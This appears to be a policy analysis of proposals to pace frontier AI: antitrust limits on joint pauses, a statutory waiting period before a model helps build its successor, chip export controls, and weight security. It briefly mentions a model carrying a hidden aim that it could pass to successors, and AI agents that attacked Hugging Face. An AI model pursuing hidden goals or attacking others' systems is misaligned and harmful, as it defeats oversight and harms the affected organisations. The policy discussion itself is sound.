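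It is unclear how much of this is still before Congress. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a Bloomberg report that the Schiff–Banks proposal had become part of that bill. Bloomberg mentioned only information sharing, so the defence bill may not protect joint delays.

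No exemption appears to have become law by the start of December. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

The companies have asked for different things. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI may well be right that its talks need no waiver, but a binding pause raises a much harder legal question.

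### European law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in the European Union (EU). Article 101(1) of one of the EU's founding treaties bans agreements that restrict competition, and expressly mentions limits on technical development. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A and B would be holding back a dangerous product rather than a cleaner one, but their agreement would also limit technical development.

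Unlike the American per se rule, European law lets companies justify even a serious restriction. Under Article 101(3), they must show four things:

- The agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable.
- Competition survives in a substantial part of the market.

A short pause after a failed test might meet the first three conditions. The fourth would be harder to meet if every frontier developer took part, although they could still compete on the price and service of their existing models.

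### The fear of a cartel

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express). He fears the rules would keep out new competitors while the exemption let the established companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a few large companies writing the rules while protected by an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

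aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps to set a safety threshold can influence when its rivals' models pass it. A pause could also be profitable, because if every frontier developer stopped, they could all spend less on training without losing customers to a better model. In the example, A loses ground to C, so it has little to gain from a sham pause. The danger of a cartel is greatest when every developer has signed, which is also when the pause would most improve safety.

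Felstead shares the general suspicion of agreements between competitors and opposes a broad exemption. He thinks a narrow one could have conditions that stop companies from using it for ordinary collusion. For example, an auditor could decide when a pause starts and ends, and the developers could not dismiss the auditor during the pause. The auditor could tell one developer about the danger without revealing another's prices, costs or release plans. New companies could join on the same terms, and every pause could end after a fixed time unless the auditor found that the danger remained.

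Such conditions would make a sham pause harder to arrange and easier to detect, though they would not remove every temptation. The Schiff–Banks bill offers some protection by requiring companies to give notice and prove their purpose, but it requires no independent auditor and sets no maximum length for a pause. It also keeps the notices secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn that the companies had agreed to stop.

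## A legal waiting period before AI may build its successor

Developers may break competition law if they agree among themselves to slow down, but not if a statute requires them to. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress for such a statute in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The statute would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026) believes Amodei is the first head of a frontier developer to propose a legal limit of this kind (*AI*, newsletter post).

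Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that developers can make it safe. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, it would stop. For now, he wants the industry to slow down during what he considers the most dangerous period.

### The five principles

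The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Hot Air's hostile commentary *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) set out the law's five parts.

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess each new frontier model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release. It would disclose serious incidents to the public but could keep sensitive details for evaluators and regulators.
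2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. They would also test how well the company protects its model weights. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them. They could be government staff or come from licensed private organisations.
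4. **A speed limit.** The company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, probably with narrow exceptions for safety and security work.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without good enough safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei suggests CAISSI, the AI safety body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no thresholds.

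States could pass stricter laws, and obeying the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports.

The second and fifth principles depend on someone recognising a dangerous model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, think this will fail because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do in future. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. This objection applies less to the waiting period, which would cover even a model that had passed every test. A regulator would only have to decide whether the model was much more capable than earlier ones, and capability is easier to measure than danger.

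### How the wait would work

Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt full recursive self-improvement, but he does not object to routine uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data. His waiting period would set a legal limit somewhere between the two.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and the waiting period is 90 days. Until 30 May, its researchers may not use the model to improve later ones. They keep using the previous model while safety staff and outside evaluators study the new one. After 30 May, the researchers may use the new model to help build its successor, which will have its own waiting period.

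A waiting period limits how often AI can build its successor, so developers could not let each model build a better one within days. If each model has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, even if training takes no time. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26. The limit might already affect developers, because Anthropic finished training at least three models between July and October 2026.

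The waiting period limits the speed of full RSI without forbidding it. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor by absorbing neutrons. The agency could make the wait substantially longer, just as operators can push the rods in further. Control rods can also shut a reactor down, which a waiting period can't do because it always ends. After 90 days a developer could let the new model design its successor alone, unless the regulator used its other powers to stop this.

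### Anthropic's trial and its delayed model

Anthropic has begun a shorter waiting period on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security staff may use it as soon as the company has approved it for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. If approval takes five days, the waiting period delays capabilities researchers by only nine days, since they would have had to wait for approval anyway.

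Amodei calls the trial an experiment and says the waiting period may get longer. He admits it is much shorter than the one he wants the law to require, but thinks even two weeks give researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to the next one.

Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model is a separate measure. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following. The company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal.

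Anthropic has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Unlike a delayed release, this limits what Anthropic's own researchers can do with the model.

Smaller research projects continue during the delay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. If they made up a third of it, for example, a six-week delay would set Anthropic back four weeks. The staff transfers may have a larger effect than the 14-day rule because they take experienced people away from capabilities work for much longer than two weeks.

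### How much time it would gain

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström estimated how much time the 14-day waits would add in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that self-improvement has taken off and that Anthropic will no longer be able to stop it after six more generations of Claude. If the company makes no progress during each wait, six waits of 14 days add 84 days. Häggström calls the assumption of six generations optimistic, because there may be fewer left. By the same method, the legal version would add 360 to 540 days.

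The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work *r* times as fast as the old one. In a wait of *W* days, they do work with the old model that would have taken *W*/*r* days with the new one. The delay is therefore

*W* − *W*/*r* = *W* × (1 − 1/*r*).

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, a 90-day wait delays research by 30 days. The table shows the total delay over six generations, assuming the same gain each time.

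| What researchers can do during the wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Häggström's assumption) | 84 days | 360 | 540 |
| Use the old model; the new one is 2 times as fast | 42 | 180 | 270 |
| Use the old model; the new one is 1.5 times as fast | 28 | 120 | 180 |
| Use the old model; the new one is 1.25 times as fast | 17 | 72 | 108 |

A waiting period has the most effect when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when self-improvement is most dangerous. If new models hardly speed up research, the wait does little harm, but there is also less self-improvement to slow down.

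Developers could reduce the delay further by rearranging their work. They could run small experiments during the wait and use the results afterwards. They could also start a long training run just before the wait began. If the run lasted three months and needed little help from the newest model, a 90-day wait might add almost no delay.

Rivals beyond the law's reach would not have to wait. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A delay of 180 days would use up a six-month lead and half of a twelve-month one. Hot Air argues that this makes the plan unworkable, and points to a road map towards genuine recursive self-improvement that 33 researchers from ByteDance and three Chinese research institutions published in September. But a road map is far from a working system, and Chinese developers learn much from American releases, so an American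 delay might slow them somewhat too.

A waiting period also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it helps to design another. With a 90-day wait, they get the full 90 days even if research is set back by only 30. If the model has a hidden aim, they may find it before the model can pass it on. Fourteen days seems short for that. METR's staff spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, although they were studying the whole company's research rather than a single model.

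### What a law would have to define

Twelve days before Amodei's essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. The waiting period is one of the more concrete answers, but much of its effect depends on definitions that Congress would have to write.

Amodei's legal version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", and the trial covers those that advance the frontier. Neither sets a numerical threshold. If the rule applied to any gain of five points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a developer improving at the recent pace of 14 points a year would have to wait about three times a year. But it could avoid waiting by training a series of models that each scored four points above the last. Congress could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the best one that had already completed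 its wait.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the wait applies only to models that advance the industry's frontier or to any model that surpasses its developer's previous best. If only the industry's frontier counts, a company that is catching up can use its new model immediately. Followers then gain on the leader during each wait, which gives the leader a reason to oppose the law. Smaller rivals have a reason to oppose the other rule, because everyone waits and the leader keeps its position.

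A company could also evade the wait by using a model before its training is finished. The 14 days start after training, but training has several stages, and a model may be useful for research before the last one ends. Or the company could declare training finished after pre-training and keep improving the model during the wait. A stricter rule would forbid the use of unfinished versions and restart the 14 days after any large improvement.

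Capability research is even harder to define. Using the new model to find faults in the software that trains models improves security, but it may also make training faster. A tool that helps researchers understand what happens inside a model can show them how to make it more capable. And if the new model writes practice problems for an older one, the older model may become a better research assistant without anyone using the new one directly. An exemption broad enough to avoid slowing safety work would also allow a good deal of capability work.

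If the company releases the model during the waiting period, a rival's researchers could buy access and use it to improve their own systems. The law would therefore also have to restrict some outside use or delay the release.

Inspectors would need access to a company's internal records to check any of this. In principle, a company could keep the new model on separate servers and log every request. Evaluators could read a sample and ask what the work was for. Restricted clusters like Anthropic's might make this easier. But the logs would have to cover AI agents as well as people, because agents can start thousands of tasks that no employee has looked at. OpenAI's failure to notice the Hugging Face attack as it happened suggests that even a company that means to obey the rule might break it without knowing.

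Anthropic's own trial does not meet this standard yet. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety and which as capability, but he does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log. Anthropic makes that judgment itself. In the same essay, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which the blog considers the best argument against his experiment.

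### The case that the wait is too weak

Häggström had compared the September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he thought 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. He wants Anthropic to stop whether or not its competitors do, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so.

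Häggström therefore agrees with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, that developers should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against this. Amodei's main worry is that rivals would continue. Häggström's method implies that if Anthropic alone adopted a 90-day wait, it would be 540 days behind after six generations. Going by the table, the delay might be smaller, perhaps 180 days, but Anthropic would probably still lose its lead.

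By the same calculation, the 14-day trial would set Anthropic back only 28 days over six generations, or less than five days per model, if each model made research 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic could probably wait longer than 14 days without falling far behind, even if it could not wait 90.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, also finds the legal version too weak. He told TechCrunch that Amodei's policies would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full RSI, and that nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right that a fixed wait cannot guarantee that progress won't accelerate. A developer limited to four generations a year could still make each improvement larger than the last, for instance by using more computing power.

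An agency with the power to lengthen the wait could respond to that if it noticed in time. That power may be the most useful part of the proposal. If Congress waited until self-improvement was obviously out of control, it would have to find inspectors, write definitions and settle lawsuits during an emergency. An agency that already enforced a 60-day wait could extend it to 180 days by changing a number. It would still need political support, and the companies would have a great deal of money at stake.

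### Ball's objection that the target is too broad

Dean Ball of OpenAI, giving his own views, set out the opposite worry on his blog Hyperdimensional in November, before Amodei proposed the wait. He distinguishes weak from strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as when ironworkers used iron tools to make iron and railways carried the material for new railways. Recursion is strong when a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which has never happened as far as Ball knows.

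Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at OpenAI and Anthropic, and almost none of strong recursion. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people still do most of the specifying. He supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, because the same capabilities could lead to new medicines and materials, and because every frontier developer's safety plan relies on increasingly capable AI.

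Amodei's proposal is milder than the ban Ball had in mind. It would delay the use of each new model, leave older ones available and probably exempt safety work. But it would still restrict weak recursion, since researchers could not use the new model for capabilities work even if they checked every line it wrote. Anyone who thinks only strong recursion is dangerous will consider this restriction unnecessary.

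But a law against strong recursion alone would be hard to enforce, because weak recursion may gradually become strong. Anthropic already rates about a quarter of its AI research at the level where Claude does most of a task and a person oversees it. If that share rose to 90% and the overseers approved nearly everything, people would still formally be in control, and a regulator would have to judge whether that control was real. The waiting period doesn't require that judgement, which is a good reason to accept some restriction of weak recursion. Ball himself admits that weak recursion could make AI improve faster than ever over the coming year and significantly raise its risks.

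In *Should We Pace AI Self Improvement*, published on the blog Noahpinion, the American think tank Institute for Progress examines how seriously to take recursive self-improvement and whether it justifies slowing frontier development. The institute is saving its policy recommendations for a second part.

### Who would benefit from the law

Some critics think Anthropic wants the law in order to hold back its competitors. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, accuses the company of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to suit the companies being regulated. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he says Anthropic's lobbyists want to define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Today's leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. Sacks fears that a startup adapting an open-weight model above 10²⁵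 FLOP would face the full set of rules.

The threshold does look low compared with the 10²⁶ that California and New York both use in their AI safety laws. But according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 covered only developers that also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That second condition would exclude nearly every startup, so Sacks's objection holds only if the bill drops it.

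The cost of compliance could still favour large companies. Tech Trenches notes that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a long wait much more easily than one trying to reach the frontier with a fraction of the money. Measuring each model against the industry's frontier would help newcomers, since the waiting period would not apply to them until they had caught up.

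Hot Air objects that Anthropic and its associates have funded or befriended most of the people qualified to evaluate frontier models, so the auditors would be Amodei's allies supervising his rivals. Much of the article is insinuation about private lives, but the shortage of independent experts is a real problem. A law could reduce it by paying for government evaluators and barring anyone with a financial interest in a developer from auditing.

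Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI has the opposite complaint. He likes Amodei's essay but thinks Anthropic has lobbied for weak rules. He says the only federal bill it has supported did none of the things the essay recommends. According to Tech Trenches, the draft bill, which became public in October, would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, although Anthropic soon said it would revise that part.

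Sacks and Bullock could both be right, because a bill can cover too many companies and still demand too little of the largest ones. Amodei now says that passing as much of his five-part programme as possible will be one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock has suggested that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei named no bill or sponsor for the waiting period.

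### Proposals to stop instead

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

| | Amodei's waiting period | Amodei's capability thresholds | The Sanders–Casar bill |
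|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the restriction? | A significantly more capable model | A model that passes a threshold without adequate safeguards | The law itself |
| What must stop? | Using that model to improve later ones | Training or deploying that model | Advanced AI development; superintelligence permanently |
| When does it end? | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides | When the safeguards are good enough | The pause ends with comprehensive regulation; the ban does not end |

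The pause would avoid most of the difficulties with the waiting period, since nobody would have to separate safety work from capability work inside a company that was still building stronger models. It would also give companies good reason to want rules quickly, because the bill would bar them from resuming until Congress or the regulators had finished. Under present law they can continue while Congress argues, so delay does not hurt them. However, a political deadlock could make the pause indefinite.

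The permanent ban is also hard to define. AI already surpasses people at some intellectual tasks and fails at others, so an agency would have to decide how many tasks count and which people to compare it with. Like Amodei's law, an American ban would leave developers in other countries free to continue.

Some opponents are suing AI companies. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *Страх от загуба на контрол*, links to a report of a lawsuit that seeks to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI. Several of these companies are also defendants in the antitrust case brought by subscribers who fear that AI will improve too slowly. A court order would not need a vote in Congress, but it would bind only the companies in the case. In an American federal court, the plaintiffs would also have to show that they themselves faced a concrete and imminent injury, which is difficult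 when the harm is a future catastrophe affecting everyone.

Congress may become more receptive in January 2027, when the Democrats take control. But a bill would still need two-thirds majorities in both houses or the signature of President Trump, who has said that the country will not be "putting on brakes".

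## Keeping chips and model weights from those who follow

An American law that slows developers at home leaves foreign ones free to catch up, so the United States might also try to make catching up harder. To catch up, they need either chips to train their own models or copies of someone else's. In his November essay, Amodei asks for strict rules at home together with export controls, limits on remote access to data centres and better protection of model weights. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him calling this combination "the best of both worlds".

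### Why chips are the easiest input to control

Chips are easier to restrict than the skilled people, data and algorithms that developers also need. They are physical goods, and very few companies can make the best ones. People can change jobs, and anyone can copy data or learn a method. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers train on. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies supply almost all of the fast memory these chips use. A government with influence over a few of these firms can therefore limit what everyone else gets. It can also count the chips, because a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of them, in buildings that draw as much power as a town.

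A rough calculation shows how much time a shortage might cost a follower. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much training compute, and the follower's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms) doubles every *d* months. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

*d* × log₂ *R* months.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. If the follower's compute also doubles every six months, its effective compute, which counts both more computing power and better algorithms, doubles in *d* = 3.4 months or so. If export controls stop its computing power from growing, *d* is about 8 months.

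| Follower's compute, compared with the leader's | Delay if its compute keeps doubling | Delay if its compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3.4 months | 8 |
| One quarter | 7 | 16 |
| One tenth | 11 | 27 |

The calculation assumes that the follower learns of new methods as quickly as everyone else. No real controls have completely stopped a rival's supply, so the last column is an upper limit on what controls could achieve under these assumptions.

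### American export controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). The bureau (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage".

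The first rules covered chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions that calculated just as fast but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection speed test with a test of performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries to catch goods that reached China through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

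The rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a manufacturer could avoid the TPP limit by selling several small chips instead of one large one.

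In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed, to its export controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the stated aims as delaying China's advanced AI and hindering the country's domestic chip industry.

In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened its chip export controls, allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. American law forbids taxes on exports, so the chips were to travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government could call its share an import tariff, as Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* explains. Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell chips could still not be sold to China.

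China then held up many of the sales itself. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

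### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers can also obtain chips without a licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers had probably taken computers with Nvidia chips into China (dpa-AFX's *Huang Admits In Bipartisan Grilling AI Chips Were Likely Smuggled To China* (2026)). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it expected to divert them. American officials are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was a major Nvidia customer, over such shipments (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

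Nobody knows how many chips got through. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China during 2024. The Indian Express reports that researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models which suggest that the developers trained them on Blackwell chips. If the finding holds up, the developers used forbidden hardware, but this would not establish whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

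Renting was a large gap in the controls. The 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese companies that could not buy the same chips.

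A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H200s) to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The capacity of linked data centres is counted together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two sites. Data centres that already serve such customers at this scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

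The threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. If 750 H200s ran for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1/400 of what it takes to train today's leading models. A company could rent that much computing power from each of several unconnected providers, but it could not easily combine the rented chips into one large training run. The company might instead hide its ownership. The rule tries to prevent this by making suppliers find out who the data centre's customers are, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a supplier who gets no adequate answer must assume the worst.

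The rule may not survive in court. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS also asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests that it doubted its own authority.

### The three chip bills

Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills that would make the controls stricter and harder for a president to relax.

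| Bill | What it controls | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Advanced AI chips sent abroad | A means of tracking their location or monitoring the owner's inventory |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of AI chips to China and other "countries of concern" | No Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months; a separate licence for each weaker shipment, with notice to Congress |
| MATCH Act | Equipment for making chips | Wider restrictions, which allies would have to adopt too |

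The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, covers data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, as well as some weaker ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to show each proposed licence to two congressional committees 30 days before issuing it and certify, among other things, that the buyer would not help China's military or intelligence services. Stricter rules would apply to chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and to any chip above 4,800 that first went on sale after 1 January 2026. The H200, at 15,800, is below the 21,000 threshold, while Blackwell chips are above it. The bill would cancel all existing licences and block new ones until the administration had given Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI.

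In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by 42 votes to 2, despite White House opposition (MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*). That version would let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution. But the president could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds majorities to override him.

The MATCH Act applies further up the supply chain, to lithography and etching machines, and names companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Earlier controls applied mostly to individual factories, so a company could buy a machine for an old plant and later move it to an advanced one. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that rely on American technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets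 China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

All three bills are now likely to become law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill. Both houses still have to pass that bill and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Negotiators made few changes. The MATCH Act would now let companies like ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission. The AI OVERWATCH Act also contains provisions against remote access, which might settle some of the doubts about the November rule.

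### What a location check can show

One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in mainland China.

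The owner can delay a chip's answer but can't speed it up, so the check can prove that the chip is near the server but not that it is far away. If the answer takes 60 milliseconds, the chip may be in China or may have a slow connection. If a chip stops answering, it may be broken, switched off or being smuggled to China, and an inspector would have to go and look. The check also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine.

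Even a perfect location check can't identify who is using a chip. A company in Beijing may rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia and use it to train a model, which is why the bills deal with renting separately. But a reliable count of chips by country would make large-scale smuggling much harder to hide, and the same records could help register chips under a treaty.

Nvidia and other companies used to argue that tracking chips was untested and perhaps impossible. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, who wrote the House bill, that his requirements were feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a chip's location for government audits. This control relies on software from a manufacturer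 that earns less if auditors find violations.

### Protecting model weights

A rival that steals the leader's weights doesn't need to train a comparable model. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Developers can slow the theft by limiting how fast data can leave their servers. Copying one terabyte takes about 12 days at one megabyte per second and more than three years at ten kilobytes per second.

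*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware before delivery. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each can probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional who looks for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
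| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's intelligence service, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same service, when the target is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND thought in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies. A system that could start a self-improvement loop would be a top-priority target for any rival state, so SL5 is the security level that matters most for the catch-up interval.

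Developers do not publish independent ratings on this scale, but Anthropic has described which attackers it plans for. The stronger protections it introduced in May 2025 were meant to stop criminal groups and most other private attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Those protections correspond roughly to SL3 at best. Anthropic has improved its security since then, but it postponed training its next model in November 2026, partly to make that model's weights harder to steal.

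RAND's scale also rates attackers by how many people they have, and AI may make that measure obsolete. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were less capable than the same number of intelligence officers, but a criminal group that controlled such agents might be able to do things RAND assumed only a state could do.

Export law now offers little help in keeping model weights from those who follow. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS never enforced it, and the November rule on remote access formally abolished it.

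### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without breaking into anything. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one to give the same answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on a project called Alpaca, in which they used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to train a small Meta model to follow instructions.

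Distillation can save a follower months of work on the later stages of training, but it does not reproduce the stronger model, and the follower still needs a good model of its own to start from. Alpaca, for example, matched the style of OpenAI's answers better than the knowledge behind them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer might easily have, so a simple limit on each account's use would not have stopped them.

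Developers can check customers' identities, look for accounts that ask similar questions and hide a model's reasoning so that rivals see only the final answer. The most reliable protection is to keep the model inside the company, which would be natural for a system that does AI research. But the public and most governments would then know less about the leader's progress.

### Models that anyone can download

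Export controls and secure servers matter less if someone publishes a comparable model. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Anthropic's unreleased models may be up to four months ahead of what it sells, so the gap between an open model and the best internal one could be as long as eight months.

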